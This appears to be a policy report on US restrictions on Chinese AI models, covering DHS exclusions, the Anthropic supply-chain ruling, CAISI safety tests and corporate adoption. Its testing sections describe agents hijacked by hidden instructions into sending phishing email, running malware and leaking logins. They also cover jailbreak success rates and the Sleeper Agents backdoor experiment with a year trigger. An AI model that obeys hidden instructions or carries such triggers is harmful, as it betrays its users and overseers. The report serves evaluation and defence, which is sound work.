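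The Reuters finding shows that a Chinese model can end up in a federal system after more than a year of warnings about Chinese AI. It does not show that Alibaba received any data, because a model can run on a government website without sending text to its developer. DHS's concern about malware in DeepSeek's models would apply equally to Qwen, as would any concern about built-in political slant. DHS has not published evidence that DeepSeek's weights are more dangerous than Alibaba's. A more likely reason for singling out DeepSeek is that FASCSA cases proceed one supplier at a time, and DeepSeek was the most famous.

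Naming one supplier lets the council examine its ownership, servers and software in detail, and means the government has to defend only one set of facts in court. This approach works well against a company like Kaspersky, whose software had few close Russian substitutes on American computers. It works less well with open-weight models, because an engineer can replace one Chinese model with another in an afternoon. The No Adversarial AI Act would reduce that kind of switching, although agencies would still have trouble finding renamed models.

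### China's response

In response, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Beijing opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect Chinese companies' lawful interests, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Mao's objection is weak when applied to the ban on DeepSeek's hosted service. A government can reasonably refuse to let its employees' questions go to a rival state, and China has made similar choices. In 2014, its central procurement agency reportedly dropped Symantec and Kaspersky from its list of approved antivirus suppliers and kept only Chinese ones. The objection is stronger for products the order covers that have no link to DeepSeek's servers, because the only reason DHS has given publicly for banning them is that they might contain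 malware.

In the week before the notice appeared, Beijing also proposed restricting exports of some advanced models for security reasons. Chan noted that AI was expected to be on the agenda when Trump and Xi Jinping met in November. If China restricted its best models, American agencies and companies would lose access to new versions whatever Washington decided, but could keep the copies they had already downloaded.

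### How courts review an exclusion

A company that wants to overturn a FASCSA order must petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice. The court can strike down an order that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, exceeds the government's powers, departs from the required procedure or lacks substantial support in the record. The government may show the court classified evidence that the company never sees.

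In September 2026 the same court ruled on another power created by FASCSA, in a case about Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 27 February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service reported that the General Services Administration also removed Anthropic from its government-wide contracts.

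The department used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of FASCSA, refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", a broader wording that makes it easier to apply to a domestic company.

The government argued that Anthropic could influence how its models behaved and that this was a security risk for the military. On 25 September two of the three judges accepted that argument and upheld the designation under FASCSA (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* described the ruling as based on a broad reading of the act and warned that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

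Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views. In August, a federal court in California reviewed the parallel designation and found it to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. If the Pentagon only wanted a model without Anthropic's conditions, it could have bought one from a competitor. The designation went further by labelling the company a danger and threatening its business with other military suppliers.

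The government's argument has some merit. A commander needs to know that a system will work in an emergency, and a supplier that objects to certain uses might restrict the system through an update. Concern about updates also helped to justify the Kaspersky ban. But every AI developer can influence its own models, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. The argument needs a further limit, such as evidence that the supplier can change a model after delivery and is likely to do so against the customer's wishes.

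DeepSeek would have a weaker case than Anthropic. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so DeepSeek probably could not use the free-speech argument that succeeded in California. It could still argue that DHS had too little evidence or had exceeded its powers, particularly by covering other companies' products. An American firm that lost sales because of the phrase "DeepSeek implementations" might have a stronger case, since it would have constitutional rights and a direct financial loss. Against either challenger, the government could cite the earlier Kaspersky case, in which the court deferred to the government.

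The Anthropic ruling makes exclusions easier to defend but may make them less informative to people outside government. Private companies that copy federal bans assume the excluded product is dangerous. If the government can also exclude a supplier after a dispute over contract terms, a bank or hospital learns less from an exclusion unless officials publish their evidence.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A narrower reading of the act would probably not help DeepSeek's hosted service, because the order against it is based on a foreign state's power to demand data. Such a reading could matter more to American companies that run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

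## Published tests of Chinese models: what risks they found and which measures reach them

DHS gave little evidence about DeepSeek's models when it ordered agencies to remove them, but other organisations had already tested earlier versions and published the results. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran the broadest tests. Like other public advisories, a published test doesn't require anyone to act, but it includes evidence that readers can examine.

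### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI released results for three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, of which only gpt-oss is open-weight. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves rather than using its hosted service. The results therefore describe the models as a company would download them.

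One test covered agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as answering email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in something an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. CAISI calls this agent hijacking and considers it a growing risk for AI agents in general. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

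Any criminal who can email the agent can try to exploit this weakness, even if the Chinese government has no interest in the user. Moving the model to an American server does not help.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent. The danger is mostly to people other than the user. A company whose staff never ask for help with a crime faces little risk unless it uses the model in a public chatbot.

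On Chinese politics, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Communist Party's inaccurate or misleading claims as the American models did. This happened less often than the ratio suggests, since TechRepublic reported that V3.1 repeated such claims in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, on questions CAISI had picked to bring them out.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to read the figures more closely than the press release. But CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. Although it found in September 2025 that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, CAISI (2026) found the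 newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones where DeepSeek did well.

### Later tests of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi models and the GLM models from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. It did not repeat the full set of security tests each time.

| Published | Main model | Obeying hidden instructions | Answering harmful requests | Repeating state narratives |
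|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 12 times as likely as US models (R1-0528) | 94%, against 8% for US models (R1-0528) | Four times as many as US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not reported | Not reported | About 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No public attack succeeded | Mixed | Not reported |
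| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Not reported | Attempted offensive cyber tasks | Not reported |

CAISI's most detailed public findings about DeepSeek's security concern models from 2025. By the time DHS released its order in July 2026, DeepSeek had moved on to V4, and CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered only ability and cost.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) weakens the idea that Chinese models are easy to hijack because they are Chinese. Testers placed hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on each model. None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, including newer ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not for as long as the closed American models. A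 buyer worried about hijacking would learn more from such a test than from the developer's nationality.

GLM-5.2 was less consistent in refusing harmful requests. It refused most of 30 questions that openly stated a malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

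The comparison is slightly unequal because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. This reflects what users of each would get, since a downloaded model comes without the developer's filters. But some of the American models' advantage comes from those filters and would disappear if an American developer published its model's weights.

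Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, but only for its ability to attack computer systems. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. In a simulated company network without active defenders, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models did much better, although the testers had turned off those models' outer filters to measure their full ability.

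### Censorship in Chinese and American models

Before testing Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI enlarged its set of questions on Chinese politics, so the model's scores are not comparable with those from September. CAISI found the model about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, much less so in English, and hardly at all in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that checks a model only in English could miss most of the censorship its Chinese-speaking customers would encounter.

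Pan and Xu (2026) made a larger comparison in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in the peer-reviewed journal PNAS Nexus. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the time, and the other Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

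DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. An invented answer can do more harm than a refusal because a refusal at least shows the user that something is missing.

Pan and Xu found that a model's origin made more difference than the language of the questions. If Chinese models simply reflected the Chinese text they learn from, switching to English should have removed most of the gap. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. These results fit the theory that developers censor models to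 satisfy regulators, though Pan and Xu caution that an observational study cannot prove it. Three of their four Chinese models also date from 2023.

American models pick up some of the same slant by another route, their training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text. About 1.64 percent of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 on scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time.

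Commercial American models also show this pattern. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) presents evidence of censorship bias in every model evaluated. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one should therefore reduce the slant, especially the refusals, but Chinese-speaking users will still encounter some of it.

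### Whether a slanted model changes opinions

Waight and colleagues cite a growing body of research showing that language models can persuade people, but they did not test this on users. Two experiments with deliberately biased models address the worry about Chinese AI more directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues later had Americans discuss political decisions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. People tended to move towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's.

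These experiments show that a slanted model can shift opinions in the short term. Neither used a Chinese model, and nobody seems to have measured whether using one for months changes Americans' opinions of China. The participants also had to discuss the subject on which the model was biased. Someone who uses DeepSeek to fix spreadsheets may never bring up Chinese politics, so the influence risk is probably concentrated among people who use a model to learn about history or the news. A count of all DeepSeek users would greatly overstate the size of this group.

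### Insecure code and hidden triggers

A political slant can also affect work unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks, varying only phrases about the customer, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". The researchers sent each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

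Without the extra phrases in the prompt, R1 wrote insecure code 19 percent of the time. Lawfare reported 16 percent for one Western open model, so R1 was not unusually bad at ordinary programming. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent.

The Tibet figure is less reliable than it looks. Fifty tasks sent five times each make 250 replies, so 27.2 percent means 68 insecure replies. If the baseline also comes from 250 replies, the increase is about 20 insecure replies. Among 121 combinations, a few would show a rise that large by chance. The grading is also imperfect, since another language model did it and agreed with a human check 91 percent of the time. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly worse code. Chinese censors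 treat all three as sensitive, and none of them is relevant to writing secure code.

R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. The researchers ran the weights without any of DeepSeek's own filters, so this behaviour must be part of the model and would persist on an American server.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. Its preferred explanation is that training the model to follow party values led it to associate the groups' names with something bad, and that this association made its code worse. Few American companies would mention Falun Gong in a prompt, so the direct damage is probably small. The finding matters more as evidence that a model can perform well in general but poorly on particular subjects without anyone intending it.

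CrowdStrike knew roughly which words to try. Someone planting a trigger on purpose would pick one that no tester would guess. If the trigger were a particular six-digit number, 30,250 prompts, each with a different number, would cover only 3 percent of the possibilities. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

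No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, but the same is true of any model whose training the buyer did not supervise. Open weights at least let outside researchers examine a model's internals, which customers of a closed American service cannot do.

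Some of the other weaknesses are also common to open models. In January 2025, Cisco researchers tried 50 harmful requests with automated jailbreaks, which worked every time on DeepSeek's R1 and 96 percent of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1. The American models CAISI chose in September 2025 included only one open-weight model, the recent gpt-oss. A company that switched from DeepSeek to an older Llama model might have gained little protection against jailbreaks.

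### Which measures reduce which risks

An agency or company can respond to these findings by moving the model to its own servers, training it further, or not using it at all. Each response deals with different risks:

| Risk | Running the weights on domestic servers | Training the model further | Device ban or procurement exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' text reaches China | Largely stops it | No effect | Stops it on the systems the rule covers |
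| Political slant | No effect | Removes some of it | Depends on the replacement |
| Insecure code on certain subjects | No effect | Uncertain | Depends on the replacement |
| A planted trigger | No effect | Unreliable | Removes it, if the agency can identify the model |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | No effect | May reduce it | Depends on the replacement |
| Criminals use the model | No effect | No effect | No effect |

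Model weights cannot send data to China by themselves, but the software around them can, so a company that runs its own copy of a model still has to control outgoing connections. For its tests, CAISI ran copies of Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models on servers it controlled.

Further training has had partial success against censorship. Perplexity's R1 1776, the American version of R1, answered many questions that the original would not. But in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1 1776 went back to refusing questions in line with Chinese policy after compression, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. The extra training had apparently hidden some of the censorship without removing it. A company that relies on such a model should test the exact copy it runs, in every language its customers use.

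Hijacking is easier to contain from outside the model. A company can stop an agent from sending money or deleting files without a person's approval, and can keep it away from passwords it does not need. These precautions also help with American models, which were hijacked in CAISI's tests too, though less often. But a person has to wait for the agent and check its work, which makes it less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax the precautions.

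Exclusion appeals to agencies with few AI specialists mainly because they do not have to analyse each of these weaknesses. Replacing R1-0528 with one of the closed American models would have improved every security result CAISI published in September 2025, but switching to another Chinese model might not have.

### The South Korean bank breaches

None of these choices affects a criminal who uses the model against someone else. In late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into South Korean banks and other financial firms, apparently with the help of AI agents. By mid-October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators had found no sign that account or card numbers had leaked.

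Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that CrowdStrike had studied the tools involved and concluded that the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model to run an autonomous security-testing tool developed in China. The attacker had also used a Zhipu model and the American model Grok in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker looking for money. Police had not identified anyone, and regulators were still investigating whether one group was behind all the breaches.

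South Korea's restrictions on DeepSeek in early 2025 protected text that Koreans might have typed into the app. Neither those restrictions nor a ban on buying the model could protect a bank from an intruder who used a DeepSeek model elsewhere. DeepSeek could close the intruder's account if the attack went through its hosted service, but nobody could withdraw a copy the intruder had already downloaded.

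A nationwide ban on Chinese models would have had the same problem, because a criminal has no reason to obey it and may not live in the country. The attacker also used American products in the same attacks, which suggests that alternatives were available. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, quoted President Lee Jae Myung as saying that AI now made it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". If so, withholding one developer's model would help only until another of similar ability became available.

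The more effective defences were at the banks. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found security gaps at 130 of them, including missing updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Officials had repeatedly called for stronger controls after earlier incidents, including a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025. An enforceable deadline for updates, like the one American agencies have for flaws on CISA's list, would address the missing updates whatever model an attacker used.

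Defenders may not have long to prepare. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Developers can add safeguards before they publish weights, but CAISI warned that users who run the model themselves can get around them. The House committee put the computing cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

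Deciding whether and when to publish a model's weights is one of the few measures that can reach attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Less than two months later, a Zhipu model of the same version appeared in CrowdStrike's account of the Korean attacks. The delay gave defenders little time, and foreign governments had no say in it.

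### Did the tests change what people used?

No published study shows that any of these tests reduced the use of Chinese models. CAISI's September 2025 release noted that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, but that growth came before it published the results. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads a month after release as R1 had at the same age, but those downloads also came before CAISI published its evaluation of the model.

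American companies kept adopting Chinese models over the following year. This makes a large deterrent effect unlikely, though adoption might have grown faster without the warnings. A better test would compare downloads of the models CAISI criticised with those of similar Chinese models it had not examined, before and after each report. This would still be difficult, because developers replace their models every few months and users move to the new version anyway.

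Download counts also wouldn't reflect one sensible response to the findings. A company that read about hijacking might keep its DeepSeek model but require approval before its agent sends email, which would lower its risk without changing how much it used the model.

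## Chinese open-weight models inside American companies

Private companies in the United States are mostly free to use Chinese AI models, so officials have tried to discourage them with warnings, critical test results and letters from Congress. Use has grown anyway. Chinese models' share of the text that American companies sent through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to 58 percent by mid-July 2026.

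### Adoption figures beside the official warnings

Chinese open models had 1.2 percent of worldwide use in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent at times in 2025, according to a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, described in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes.

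Officials began to object early in this rise. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and proposed that federal agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese models (Gizmodo, *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*). That September CAISI published unfavourable test results for DeepSeek. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese firms of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Six days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee announced an investigation of American companies that used Chinese models, starting with Airbnb and the software company Anysphere.

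American companies did not visibly cut back on Chinese models. Reports suggest their use rose during 2026, though the exact share is uncertain. Quartz reported that they sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February to early July 2026, with a peak of 46 percent. Fortune (2026) reported a record 58 percent for mid-July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) relayed an estimate of 63 percent for the first week of July, which is hard to reconcile with Quartz's peak unless the two used different methods.

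| Period | Whose tokens | Chinese models' share | Official warnings in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | All OpenRouter users | 1.2% (open models only) | None |
| January to June 2025 | American companies | 4.5% | Agency bans on DeepSeek; House committee's DeepSeek report |
| 8 February to early July 2026 | American companies | Over 30% every week | White House memo; letters to Airbnb and Anysphere |
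| Mid-July 2026 | American companies | 58% | Threat of sanctions from the Treasury secretary that month |
| 7–13 September 2026 | All users | At least 48% | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory |
| 5–11 October 2026 | All users | At least 50% | None |
| 16–22 November 2026 | All users | At least 53% | House committees' report |

The drop between July and September reflects a change in what was counted, not a fall in use. The later rows cover customers worldwide and seem to count only the most popular models. In the September week, Chinese and American models together accounted for 83 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, and the remaining third or so was not assigned to any country.

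Chinese models processed 7.9 percent more tokens in the week of the September advisory than in the week before, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). DHS published its removal order on 20 October, and DeepSeek ranked first that week for the third week running, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

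Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the total for Chinese models fell 6.7 percent in the week to 22 November, while traffic on the whole platform grew 8.2 percent. The House committees published their report on Friday 20 November, so it could have affected only the last three days of that week. The drop more likely reflects how the total is calculated, since it counts only the six Chinese models in the top nine. The total fell by about 8 trillion tokens, roughly what the two smallest of those six processed together. If one or two Chinese models of that size had dropped out of the top nine, the total would have fallen by about as much even if nobody had stopped using them.

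A better test would compare the developers that the September advisory accused with those it left out. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported weekly growth rates for some leading models a month after the advisory. The leading models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which the agencies had accused, grew by 60 and 26 percent, compared with 19 and 27 percent for those from Xiaomi and Tencent, which the advisory left out. These figures don't suggest that customers avoided the accused companies, but four models over one week is a very small sample, and Chu's newspaper, Global Times, belongs to the Chinese state.

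### The September advisory was about copying

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on answers from American models. The agencies described a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that let Chinese developers get around American companies' regional restrictions. They also described bulk purchases of premium subscriptions for whole teams to share.

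The advisory dealt with the copying of American models, rather than simply telling users to stop using the Chinese ones. The agencies recommended three immediate actions, all for American AI companies: watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter answers to suspected copiers, and share what they learn with one another. A retailer deciding whether to run Qwen would learn a lot about how Alibaba built it but very little about whether it was safe for customers' data.

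The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That may even have encouraged some readers, because a buyer who cared mainly about price could conclude that Kimi offered some of Fable's ability for much less money. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, had given buyers a better reason for caution in April. He argued, Axios reported, that copied abilities might not last as American companies got better at blocking the copying.

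CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that distillation is also common in legitimate research, and that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own use of other people's work. The agencies accepted the first point but called the Chinese campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". Growth after 8 September is poor evidence that companies ignore security advice, because the advisory contained no such advice for most of them. The House committees' letters and their November report come much closer to telling companies to stop.

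### What the adoption figures miss

OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare prices and switch between models, so its customers probably turn to cheap models sooner than most. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or a big cloud provider, as well as those that run their own copy of a Chinese model. The media company Thomson Reuters, for instance, told Reuters that it runs a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen entirely on its own systems.

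Token counts also exaggerate the commercial importance of cheap models. In a hypothetical market where Chinese models process 60 of every 100 tokens and American models cost five times as much per token, customers would spend $60 on Chinese models for every $200 they spend on American ones. Chinese models would then account for only 23 percent of spending.

*Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports, using OpenRouter's own data, that the platform's customers spent more on carrying out software work than on any other kind of task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of the spending on this work, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent.

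Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, covers a broader group of firms. Nolan reported that 6.1 percent of those that paid for AI in July 2026 bought from platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Chinese models came to dominate American companies' traffic on OpenRouter during those months, so this modest rise suggests that a fairly small number of heavy users produced much of the surge. But Ramp's measure includes platform customers that use only American open models, and it misses anyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it without such a platform.

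Downloads capture that last group better. The committees found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a download may end up on a student's laptop or serve millions of customers, and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. An annual figure also cannot show whether downloads fell after a warning.

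### Airbnb: Qwen on American servers

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American service providers' servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on the Chinese model Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* quoted his explanation that it was "fast and cheap". By November 2026 the company was more guarded, telling Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese ones. Both statements could be true if Airbnb uses Qwen heavily but uses US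 models far more.

Support cases can contain addresses, payment disputes and complaints about named people, so where the model runs matters a lot. The committees accepted that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A model's political slant is also unlikely to show up often in refund requests. Airbnb has more reason to worry about strangers hiding instructions in their messages, and some Chinese models were poor at resisting hidden instructions in CAISI's tests.

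### Cursor: a Chinese model under an American name

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 as its own flagship model. Anysphere had built it on a base model from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. The committees noted that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Customers with a policy against Chinese models could have broken it without knowing.

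A company can easily hide a model's origin after adapting and renaming it. The altered weights stay on the company's servers, and customers see only the model's answers. Asking the model who made it doesn't help much, because the company can train it to give any name.

If another software firm builds a product on top of this one, its customers are one step further from the original developer. Their supplier may believe that it bought an American model.

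Anysphere had an ordinary commercial reason to start from someone else's model, since adapting a good model costs much less than training a large one from scratch. The company said that Composer 2 performed about as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. An adapted base model is also harder to replace than a chatbot, because Anysphere would have to repeat its own training on the new base and check that the result was as good at writing code.

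### DoorDash: 25 families and a six-month estimate

In July, the committees extended the investigation to the food delivery company DoorDash in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). DoorDash told them its engineers had tried or downloaded models from at least six developers in China. The company had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of these models, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run.

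The 25 families that met the threshold could represent as little as $125,000 of computing in total, a trivial amount for a company of DoorDash's size, so their number is less alarming than it sounds. The total could be far higher, but the number of families alone is not enough to determine it.

DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. American carriers have needed years to remove their Huawei equipment. If DoorDash is typical, companies could still replace Chinese models fairly easily, which weakens the claim that they are already locked in. But it would also mean that a restriction in 2026 would do less damage than the same restriction after companies had spent several more years building on these models.

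DoorDash also mixes American and Chinese models within a single task. Eastern Mirror described an internal code-review system that sends the difficult parts to a leading American model and the simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this system worked better and cost less than its earlier setup.

### Why companies choose these models

American companies choose Chinese models first for their price. The heads of several companies, including Coinbase and the startup Lindy, publicly promoted the models as a way to cut costs, according to Slashdot. For many tasks, companies also gain nothing from using the strongest model available. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find business leads, told Fortune (2026) that more than 90 percent of people do not need Anthropic's best models and that "we need something good enough".

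Companies also value the control that open-weight models give them. A company can adapt such a model to its own data and keep that data away from an AI developer that might one day compete with it, as Nolan noted. American open models offer the same control, but the best of them placed tenth in the independent ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

In their letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees recognised that Chinese models could offer good performance, lower costs and more customisation. They did not allege that any of the three companies had broken the law. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was harsher, telling Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that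 companies will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost. This is too sweeping, since Airbnb uses American servers, but it is fair to say that none of the three companies would suffer most of the harm if the country became dependent on China.

### What the Entity List does and does not stop

Zhipu (Z.ai) has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. American exporters need a licence, which the department can refuse, to supply listed companies with goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. The listing can therefore make it harder for Zhipu to obtain advanced chips, or American equipment and technical help.

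But the list controls only what Americans send to Zhipu, so an American company can still download Zhipu's published weights and run them without needing permission. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in 2026, a year and a half after the listing, became the fastest-spreading model of the year on the American hosting platform Vercel. The number of Vercel customers using it grew about 80-fold in its first full week, Quartz reported. The listing also does not stop criminals from removing the safeguards from a published model.

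Treasury sanctions would go further, since they generally bar Americans from doing business with the named company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that Washington could impose them on Chinese developers that steal American technology through distillation. Sanctions could block payments to Moonshot from American cloud companies. They would have less effect on Airbnb and DoorDash, which told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing.

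### Options short of a ban

Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the July release of Kimi K3 had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Most proposals since then would make Chinese models more visible or less attractive without banning them.

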